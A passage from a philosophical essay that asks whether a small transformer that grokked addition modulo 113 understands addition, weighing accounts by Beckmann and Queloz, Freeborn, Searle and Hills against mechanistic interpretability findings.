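| Compression | A single circuit replaces the store of memorized cases |
| Grasp, as an ability to draw new inferences | The network answers pairs it never trained on |
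| Criteria linked to justification | Wide scope, consistent use and a "pursuit of simplicity via weight decay" |

Nanda and colleagues' evidence from inside the network supports the entries on factivity, unification and scope well, but the entry on explanatory connections is less secure. The identities explain why the circuit works, but a network could rely on them without representing them as reasons, and stricter accounts of understanding require it to represent them that way.

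The appeal to weight decay is the weakest part of the list. Weight decay is a penalty that researchers choose, and it favours whichever solution needs less weight. In ungrokking, the same penalty pushed networks from the rule back to memorized answers, so it doesn't favour simplicity as a guide to the truth, the way a scientist does. Doshi and colleagues' networks also developed wave-like neurons without any weight decay. Those networks applied the rule to unseen pairs but kept using memorized answers for the mislabelled examples, so they would fall short on consistent use as well.

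### A frozen circuit and a crowded model

Beckmann and Queloz limit their claim using a distinction from psychology between crystallized intelligence, which applies what a person has already learned, and fluid intelligence, which solves new kinds of problems. The circuit is a case of crystallized understanding because it stops changing when training ends and gives the network no way to work out a different rule from a few examples.

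They point to ARC-AGI as a test of fluid understanding in language models. Its puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few worked examples, which they say is usually harder for language models than for people. That assessment is dated, since later models have scored much higher than earlier ones on the original version of the test. High scores on it aren't evidence about a small network trained on one table, because such a network can't take these puzzles as input.

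The other limit they describe concerns large models, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model may contain a good circuit that doesn't decide its answers. They cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit which handles logical form correctly, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible. These mechanisms can outweigh the circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for simpler explanations, whereas language models seem to lack this kind of central control.

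They also cite work by Merullo and colleagues that partly separates the mechanisms for recall and reasoning. Removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs damaged its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

The small network is a much cleaner case. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the circuit's five frequencies in the scores, the network did better, so no competing mechanism was helping it by the end of training. This makes modular addition good evidence that training can produce principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense.

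### A lower bar, and what it takes to meet it

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately "thin" account that doesn't presuppose a human mind. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of some property of a target if it meets four criteria:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
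3. Bridge principles, meaning stable links, connect the terms of the model to those of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Here the target is addition modulo 113, and the property is the correct answer for each pair. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe had a little, because he could use his tables of observations to predict where Mars would be. Kepler had more, because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton had more still, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

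The bridge principles include the rule that assigns a symbol to each number and the rule that the highest-scoring candidate is the answer. Freeborn requires that they be fixed in advance and run automatically, and he counts them as part of the system that understands. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 without zero have the same table after the symbols are renamed, so the same trained weights could belong to one system that understands addition and another that understands multiplication, depending only on what the symbols stand for. Freeborn can accept this odd result because he attributes understanding to the whole system and not to the weights, but it means that the circuit alone doesn't determine what the system understands.

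His criteria also depend on telling tracking from memorizing, and he suggests two signs of tracking. First, the system should keep giving right answers when features irrelevant to the property change. In modular addition, raising the first number by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so a network that answers 2 for 110 + 5 should also answer 2 for 111 + 4. Second, the length of the system's effective description should not grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

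Freeborn treats these tests as complementary measures of one requirement, but a complete lookup table passes only the first. It passes perfectly because it gives the right answer for 111 + 4 and for every other pair with the same sum. It fails the test of description length because it stores every answer separately. We would expect this from Block's argument, since the first test measures only behaviour.

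### What one network's waves show

Freeborn illustrated the account with a two-layer transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. He trained it on a random 60% of the pairs, twice the share that Nanda and colleagues had used.

He then took the scores the trained network gave each candidate answer over the whole table and broke them down into waves. A table of this size can contain 12,769 components, one for each pairing of a frequency in *a* with a frequency in *b*. If the scores depend only on *a* + *b*, only the 113 components in which the two frequencies match can have any strength. Freeborn found that the strength was heavily concentrated in a small part of the spectrum. He takes this to show that the network is correct "for the right kind of reason", because its internal representation tracks a real regularity.

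The spectrum alone doesn't show that much, because it describes the network's output scores, and a lookup table could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a complete table gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other candidate 0. Those scores also depend only on *a* + *b*, so they too are confined to the 113 matching components. But the table's scores are equally strong in all 113, while those of a network that uses Fourier multiplication are strong in only a few. A spectrum confined to the matching components is therefore evidence against a table only if few of them are strong.

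Freeborn says he wasn't trying to reconstruct the circuit in detail, and he relies on Nanda and colleagues for what happens inside the network. He also says nothing in his experiment suggests that the network grasps arithmetic beyond this one setting.

His account implies that Nanda and colleagues' network came close to meeting the first criterion late in the plateau but still failed the fourth. The network already contained much of the circuit by then, but its answers to unseen pairs were mostly wrong because memorized answers interfered. It had a fairly good model of addition but couldn't yet use it to derive the right answers, so its understanding, if it has any, developed in stages.

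### Understanding in patches

Freeborn doesn't think most networks are like this one. According to his "fractured understanding hypothesis", deep learning usually produces a patchwork of local regularities, each reliable in its own region, rather than the few general principles a scientist would want. He gives three reasons. A flexible network can represent many patchworks. Training improves a network in small steps and tends to reach a patchwork first. And once the training error is low, little pushes the network to reorganize.

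He uses an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis to explain what a patchwork lacks. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the others, whereas a "monstrous" theory is a collection of separate claims. While a network relies on memorized answers, its success on 3 + 4 is no reason to expect success on 50 + 60. After grokking, the same circuit produces both answers, so success on one is evidence that the network will succeed on the other.

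In another of Freeborn's examples, a network learned the positions of Mars in the sky from Brahe's observations. When it fitted the positions directly, it followed the curve between them but did not represent an orbit. It recovered the orbit's eccentricity (0.096, against a modern value of 0.093) only when elliptical motion was already built into the procedure. The modular-addition network had no such help, since it received arbitrary symbols and learned to place them on circles.

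Freeborn attributes the exception to weight decay and to a target with a simple regularity that the network can represent. He overstates the role of weight decay by claiming that a network without it stays in the memorization regime indefinitely. He cites Power and colleagues, but their best-known run generalized without weight decay.

### Understanding as compression

Compression appears in both accounts. Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2018 work for it. The thought is that someone who understands a subject can replace many separate facts with something compact that yields them all. Freeborn makes this precise with the principle of minimum description length. If *L*(*D*) is the number of bits needed to list the data one by one, a hypothesis *H* compresses the data when

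$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained.

A training set that covers 30% of the 113-by-113 table has about 3,830 pairs. At 6.8 bits each, their answers take about 26,000 bits. A lookup table accounts for every answer but is also 26,000 bits long, so it saves nothing. A version of Fourier multiplication can be specified by the five frequencies it uses, out of 56, and a fixed program that turns those frequencies into answers. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose the frequencies, so the choice takes 22 bits. The program stays the same length as the training set grows, and it also gives the answers to the other 8,900 or so pairs.

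These figures describe the function the network computes, not its weights. A one-layer transformer of the usual size for this task has more than 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up over six million bits, far more than the table they are supposed to improve on.

### Measuring the fall in complexity

Most of those bits are noise left over from the random starting weights and from training. To find the structure underneath, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified the weights as far as they could while keeping the network's loss on its data within a fixed tolerance of its original value (*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*). They rounded the weights and, where it saved space, kept only the strongest directions in each weight matrix. A search program tried different amounts of each simplification, and an ordinary file compressor shrank the result. The size of the smallest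 file is an upper limit on the network's complexity, since a better method might find a shorter description.

They applied this to transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20% or 30% of the table. Complexity rose while the networks memorized their training examples and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity stayed complex and didn't generalize during the experiment. So the change from stored answers to a rule is visible in the weights too, even to someone who knows nothing about circles or frequencies.

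The result depends on a good enough compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights without simplifying them first, the compressed size hardly changed during training. When they only rounded the weights, they missed the rise and fall in networks that learned addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. Their main tolerance was also generous, since it allowed a simplified network to give the right answer a probability of only about 37% on a typical training example. However, the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

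Other measures give some support. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) proposed counting the fewest linear mappings needed to simulate a network. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that several indirect measures of complexity fall together when a network generalizes, but presents its explanation for transformers only as a hypothesis.

Grokking compresses a network's earlier solution, but the weights still take more bits to describe than the answers the network was trained on. DeMoss and colleagues say their method compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. If naive compression leaves the weights near their original six or seven million bits, the best description of a network still takes very roughly 200,000 bits. That is about ten times as many as the answers in a training set covering 20% of the table, and more than twice as many as all the answers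 in the table.

### Whether compression is enough

A defender of understanding as compression might reply that only the function matters, not the weights, but then a lookup table does just as well. The Python expression (a+b)%113 gives the answer for any pair in nine characters, or 72 bits. Running it over every pair generates the complete answer table, so the table has a very short description too. A table with a random 30% of its cells filled has a much longer one, because it takes about 11,000 bits just to specify which cells are filled. A machine that looks up answers in the complete table makes no use of the table's short description. If the existence of such a description were enough for understanding, a version of Block's machine that looked up sums would understand addition.

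So whatever the system uses to produce its answers has to be compact. The structure of the algorithm is a better guide to this than the number of bits in the weights, because so many of those bits make no difference to the answers. The network uses a set of coordinates for each number and a way to combine them, whereas a table needs a separate answer for every pair.

Even compression that a system uses can capture the wrong regularity, which is why Freeborn calls compression "necessary but not sufficient". His example is a network that classifies images by their background because the background happened to go with the right label in training. Similarly, if every training pair for addition modulo 113 added up to less than 113, ordinary addition would fit the data perfectly and have a shorter description than modular addition. But it would give 115 for 110 + 5, where the right answer is 2.

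A pocket calculator avoids all these problems. It uses a compact procedure that captures the right regularity, and fixed conventions link its keys and display to numbers. It therefore seems to meet all four of Freeborn's criteria for understanding addition within its range. He could accept this, since he doesn't claim to analyse the ordinary concept of understanding and allows that understanding comes in degrees.

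The calculator is a harder case for Beckmann and Queloz. It meets most of their conditions about as well as the network does, yet few people would credit it with principled understanding. They could reply that the network discovered its principle, whereas engineers built the procedure into the calculator. But a copy of the trained weights on another computer has the same circuit without having discovered anything. If understanding requires discovery, it depends partly on a system's history, which their conditions leave out. Otherwise, they have to grant the calculator about as much understanding of addition as the network has of addition modulo 113.

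## What stricter accounts of understanding require

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle wrote that his adding machine, like his car, understands nothing. He considered it a metaphor to say that such a machine knows how to add, and thought the metaphor comes naturally because tools serve our purposes. He would have said that a grokked network understands nothing either, whatever researchers found in its weights. Other accounts are less strict than Searle's but still require more than a compact circuit. The system must know why its method works, or be able to use its rule for something else.

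### Running the network by hand

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he hands out answers that a native speaker could have written, still without understanding any of it. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Block's argument leaves room for a machine that does something better than look up its replies, but Searle's applies to every program, because a person could follow any formal procedure without understanding what the symbols mean.

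A one-layer transformer is small enough for a person to carry out its computation by hand. Suppose a woman is given two of 113 unfamiliar shapes. She looks up a list of values for each, then follows a manual's instructions for multiplying and adding those values to find which shape to hand back. Each answer takes roughly 300,000 multiplications, or a few months' work. The shapes are numbers only because the experimenters treat them that way, and although the woman knows arithmetic, nothing she is given indicates that the shapes are numbers or that she is adding them.

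According to the systems reply, the woman is only one part of a system that also includes the manual, and the whole system may understand even if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Block, Daniel Dennett and Jack Copeland among its proponents. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

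John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, compared this situation to Jekyll and Hyde in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Hyde, who carries out the steps, doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll, the process he carries out, does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". Copeland makes a similar point using unconscious processing. Parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person has no idea how to solve them.

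These replies expose a gap in Searle's argument, because even if whoever does the work doesn't understand, something else might. But they don't show that the network understands. Whether it does depends on McCarthy's "other conditions", which McCarthy and Searle would not have agreed on. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and treats the properties of modern neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. But better performance can't refute him, because he granted from the start that a program might answer as well as a native speaker.

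### What the circles can fix

One proposal is that the shapes, if they mean anything to the network, get their meaning from structure. A grokked network places its 113 symbols on circles, and the relations among the points match the relations among the remainders modulo 113. Perhaps this match makes the points stand for remainders. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes relational grounding, which concerns relations among a model's own representations, from referential grounding, which connects them to things outside the model. Relational grounding is the obvious candidate here because the network receives only symbols.

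However, matching structures are easy to find, an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) explains that the claim that some relation gives two sets the same structure is trivial. It answers that a match can ground meaning if the relations play a role in how the system functions.

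In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) turns this answer into two conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to its internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the target. Distances in the activity of a frog's neurons might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match would not help explain the frog's success.

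Nanda and colleagues' network does well on both conditions. Its answers get worse when any of its five frequencies is removed, and they improve when everything else is removed from the scores, which makes the scores fit the circles more closely.

The remaining difficulty, which also arose for Freeborn's account, is that the same weights would serve for any domain with the same structure, such as the turns of a wheel with 113 notches or the multiplication of the 113 nonzero squares modulo 227. Even if we specify that the domain is addition, the table doesn't determine which symbol is which number. Modulo 7, for example, multiplying every number by 3 turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true, and the same holds for every other entry. Somebody who knew only the pattern of the table therefore couldn't tell which symbol stood for 1. With 113 symbols, there are 112 equally good ways to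 assign the numbers, and only zero has the same symbol in all of them. The circles don't determine the assignment either, because numbers that are neighbours at one frequency are far apart at another, and there is no better reason to read the usual order from one frequency than from any other.

Williams suggests that a system's history can narrow the choice of task. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, but the habit lasted because such things were usually food, so catching food is the frog's task. The network's training rewarded whichever symbol the table listed, and would have changed the weights in the same way whatever the symbols stood for. This history supports "fill in the table" as the task but not "add these numbers". Williams similarly notes that the first stage of training a language model rewards the likely next word, whether or not it makes the sentence true.

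In mathematics, grasping the structure may be enough for understanding. A physical object is more than its relations to other things, but structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics hold that a number is only a position in a structure. If they are right, the network has captured everything there is to capture about the table, even though a notched wheel shares the same structure. But a pupil also knows that subtracting 113 from 115 leaves 2, while the network cannot represent 115. The network therefore understands, at most, a cyclic structure with 113 elements.

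Even this conclusion depends on conceptual role semantics, the disputed theory that a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in thought. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them, and calls it debatable whether the geometry of a model's vectors is enough. Anders Søgaard has argued that machines can have meanings based on inference, and therefore understanding. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reply that language models encode relations among symbols and have no semantics. Studying the modular-addition network can't settle this dispute, because both sides could accept the same description of its weights.

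### Using an identity and knowing why it holds

Someone might grant that the network's states are about addition but argue that it lacks understanding because it doesn't know why its method works. The method relies on the angle-addition identities.

The addition formula for the cosine follows from rotating the unit circle by β. The rotation moves the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The point at angle α is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1). After the rotation, it is the same combination of the two moved points, and its angle is α + β, so its horizontal coordinate, cos(α + β), equals cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

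A person who follows this can also work out what would happen if the method changed. Changing the sign of sin β reverses the direction of rotation around the circle, so the same steps would subtract the second number instead of adding it. A researcher could make that change to the weights, but the network has no way to work out the result beforehand.

The philosopher Alison Hills (2016) made this kind of requirement precise. Suppose *q* is the reason why *p* is true. For example, *p* could be the fact that 110 + 5 gives 2 modulo 113, and *q* the fact that 110/113 of a turn plus 5/113 of a turn makes one full turn and 2/113 more. The letters *p′* and *q′* stand for a similar fact and its reason. According to Hills, someone who understands why *p* is true believes that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason, and has six abilities.

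| Ability | Does the modular-addition network have it? |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation of why *p* | No, because it takes in two numbers and nothing else |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | No, because it outputs a single number |
| Conclude that *p* from *q* | Partly, because its later stages turn the combined angle into the right answer |
| Conclude that *p′* from *q′* | Partly, because it does this for every pair in the table but not for another modulus |
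| Given *p*, supply *q* | No |
| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | No |

The network's partial successes distinguish it from a complete lookup table, which would fail all six tests because it never uses the angles. When Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons' activity with formulas built from the angles, the later stages still produced the right answers. Whether the network believes anything is as contested as whether it understands.

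The network's limited input and output do not fully explain why it fails the other tests. Hills asks what someone can do in suitable circumstances, so a gagged person still understands, and removing the gag lets the person say something they already know. Connecting the network to a text output would not have the same effect, because its weights contain coordinates and a way to combine them but nothing that presents the angles as the reason for the answer. A larger model could learn to give that explanation, though it might use a separate mechanism to do so, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the one.

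Some philosophers deny that understanding requires special abilities and hold that understanding why something is so is just knowing a correct explanation of it. The network doesn't understand on this view either, because it has no explanation to know. Freeborn doesn't claim that his criteria are sufficient for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, especially those that involve causal explanation. The network can therefore meet his criteria and fail most of Hills's without contradiction.

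### Skills that people can't explain

People also follow rules that they can't state. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", though few could explain the order. We would normally say that such a speaker knows how to order adjectives, not that she understands why they go in that order. Tacit skill is therefore a reason to credit the network with know-how, but it doesn't meet Hills's requirement.

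The speaker can also notice when other people break the rule she follows and correct her own slips, whereas the network computes each answer in a single pass and has no step for checking the result.

Dennett calls this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". One of his main examples in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) is arithmetic. Computers used to be people whose job required some knowledge of mathematics, until Alan Turing showed that a machine could do the work without knowing what arithmetic is. The grokked network seems to fit the phrase well. But Dennett also thinks that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences, so he doesn't set a threshold that the network fails to meet. The network has one competence that might contribute to comprehension in a system with many others, but that competence provides little comprehension by itself.

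Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, observe that a person who can explain a task can usually also carry it out, predict its results and find mistakes in it. They argue that language models often lack this integration, because different mechanisms may support each ability. In an example they take from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages. Queloz and Beckmann object that the model's explanation and its diagnosis of the mistake were real abilities, and that we can't tell from its behaviour why they failed to guide its writing.

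A mechanism can also serve several purposes. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to use a circle with twelve positions. This reuse is much better evidence that a rule is available for other uses than a network trained on one table could provide, though it doesn't show that the model can report the rule.

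### Trust as the test of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann don't make explanation a general requirement for understanding. On their new account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states non-accidentally match the relevant structure of the domain and the model uses that match to get reliable answers. They separate the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry controls the output. Late in the plateau, the modular-addition network had a fairly accurate circuit with little hold. By the end of training, the circuit controlled the output reliably but still covered only the addition table.

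This distinction makes failures harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist and coped badly with forced detours, so they concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's activity and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, rather than to the map itself.

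Queloz and Beckmann also argue against critics who say AI models do nothing but multiply matrices or match patterns. That description doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, because it is equally true of good and bad diagnoses. She needs to know whether the model tracks the causes of the disease or only the usual wording of medical texts. They argue that any vocabulary able to express this difference brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

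Modular addition supports only half of this argument. The memorizing network and the grokked one both multiply matrices, so that description doesn't distinguish them. But we can distinguish them by saying that one memorized answers and the other uses Fourier multiplication. That is enough to judge whether to trust each network on unseen pairs, and it doesn't imply that either one understands. The argument is more persuasive for a medical model, because nobody has such a complete description of its mechanism.

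### Whose understanding it is

Nanda and colleagues can explain why the network's algorithm works and predict the effects of changing it. They pass Hills's tests easily, so perhaps the understanding belongs to them and not to the network. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the aim of interpretability research as explanatory understanding, which here means the researchers' understanding. The dispute over rearrangements produced three successive explanations of one kind of network, which shows how much the researchers' understanding can change while the networks stay the same.

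In the network, the coordinates of the two numbers determine the answer, which is a reason to think the algorithm exists in the network and not only in the researchers' descriptions. Mars, by contrast, moves in an ellipse, but nothing inside the planet represents its position and steers it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, 2026) offers broader evidence of this kind. McCoy replaced the whole process by which a network produces its representations with an equation that describes a symbolic structure, and the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. McCoy also used the symbolic description to change a language model's behaviour in targeted ways, which would be hard to explain if the structure were only in the analyst's mind.

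*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that circuits are not the only useful way to describe a network. In the 1990s, researchers described some networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a limited number of states. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) criticizes much of the work on grokking for giving only a partial account of the mechanism and for not explaining why a good progress measure captures grokking. This criticism applies more to claims based on tracking such measures than to the interventions on Nanda and colleagues' finished network.

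Different circuits can also give the same answers within a single model. Queloz and Beckmann cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could sustain its performance on a task, while penalizing the reuse of connections from earlier searches. They found several sets with little overlap. Finding that one sound circuit is inactive therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding in that case, because another may be producing the answer. Finding a crude shortcut doesn't prove it either, because shortcuts can correct one another, as the two parts of Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 do.

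On this view, a clock network and a pizza network could both understand modular addition, just as two pupils can both understand it while using different valid methods. The difference matters when it leads to different mistakes, as it did for the pizza network that had only one circle left. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. Such a criterion could show whether the clock and pizza algorithms count as the same at a given level of abstraction, but not which level matters for understanding.

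### What experiments could settle

In its section on the philosophy of understanding, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) separates the question of what understanding is from the question of how we could tell whether a model has it. Experiments can help most with the second question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out four conditions for relying on representations (information, exploitability, behaviour and role) and argues that interpretability methods can test all of them.

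Researchers could test whether a rule is available for other purposes by taking a network that has grokked addition and training it on subtraction with the same symbols. If it can reuse the circles on which it represents numbers, it should need fewer examples than a new network or one that has only memorized sums. They could test self-correction by training the network to judge proposed answers, then removing the key frequencies to see whether its judgements depend on the circuit it uses to add. To test reporting, they would need a model that both adds and explains how it does so. If they changed how the model adds and its explanation stayed the same, the explanation would not be a report of its method.

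The results would show which requirements a network meets, but not which ones are necessary for understanding. Hills's critics could agree with her about every row of the table and still deny that the abilities are necessary. Experiments are even less able to settle whether the shapes are numbers, since a network that adds modulo 113 and one that multiplies squares modulo 227 could have the same weights.

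Which requirements matter may depend partly on why someone is asking whether the network understands. Someone who wants to rely on its sums only needs to know that its mechanism is sound and which inputs it covers. But the network cannot explain to a pupil why 110 + 5 gives 2 modulo 113.
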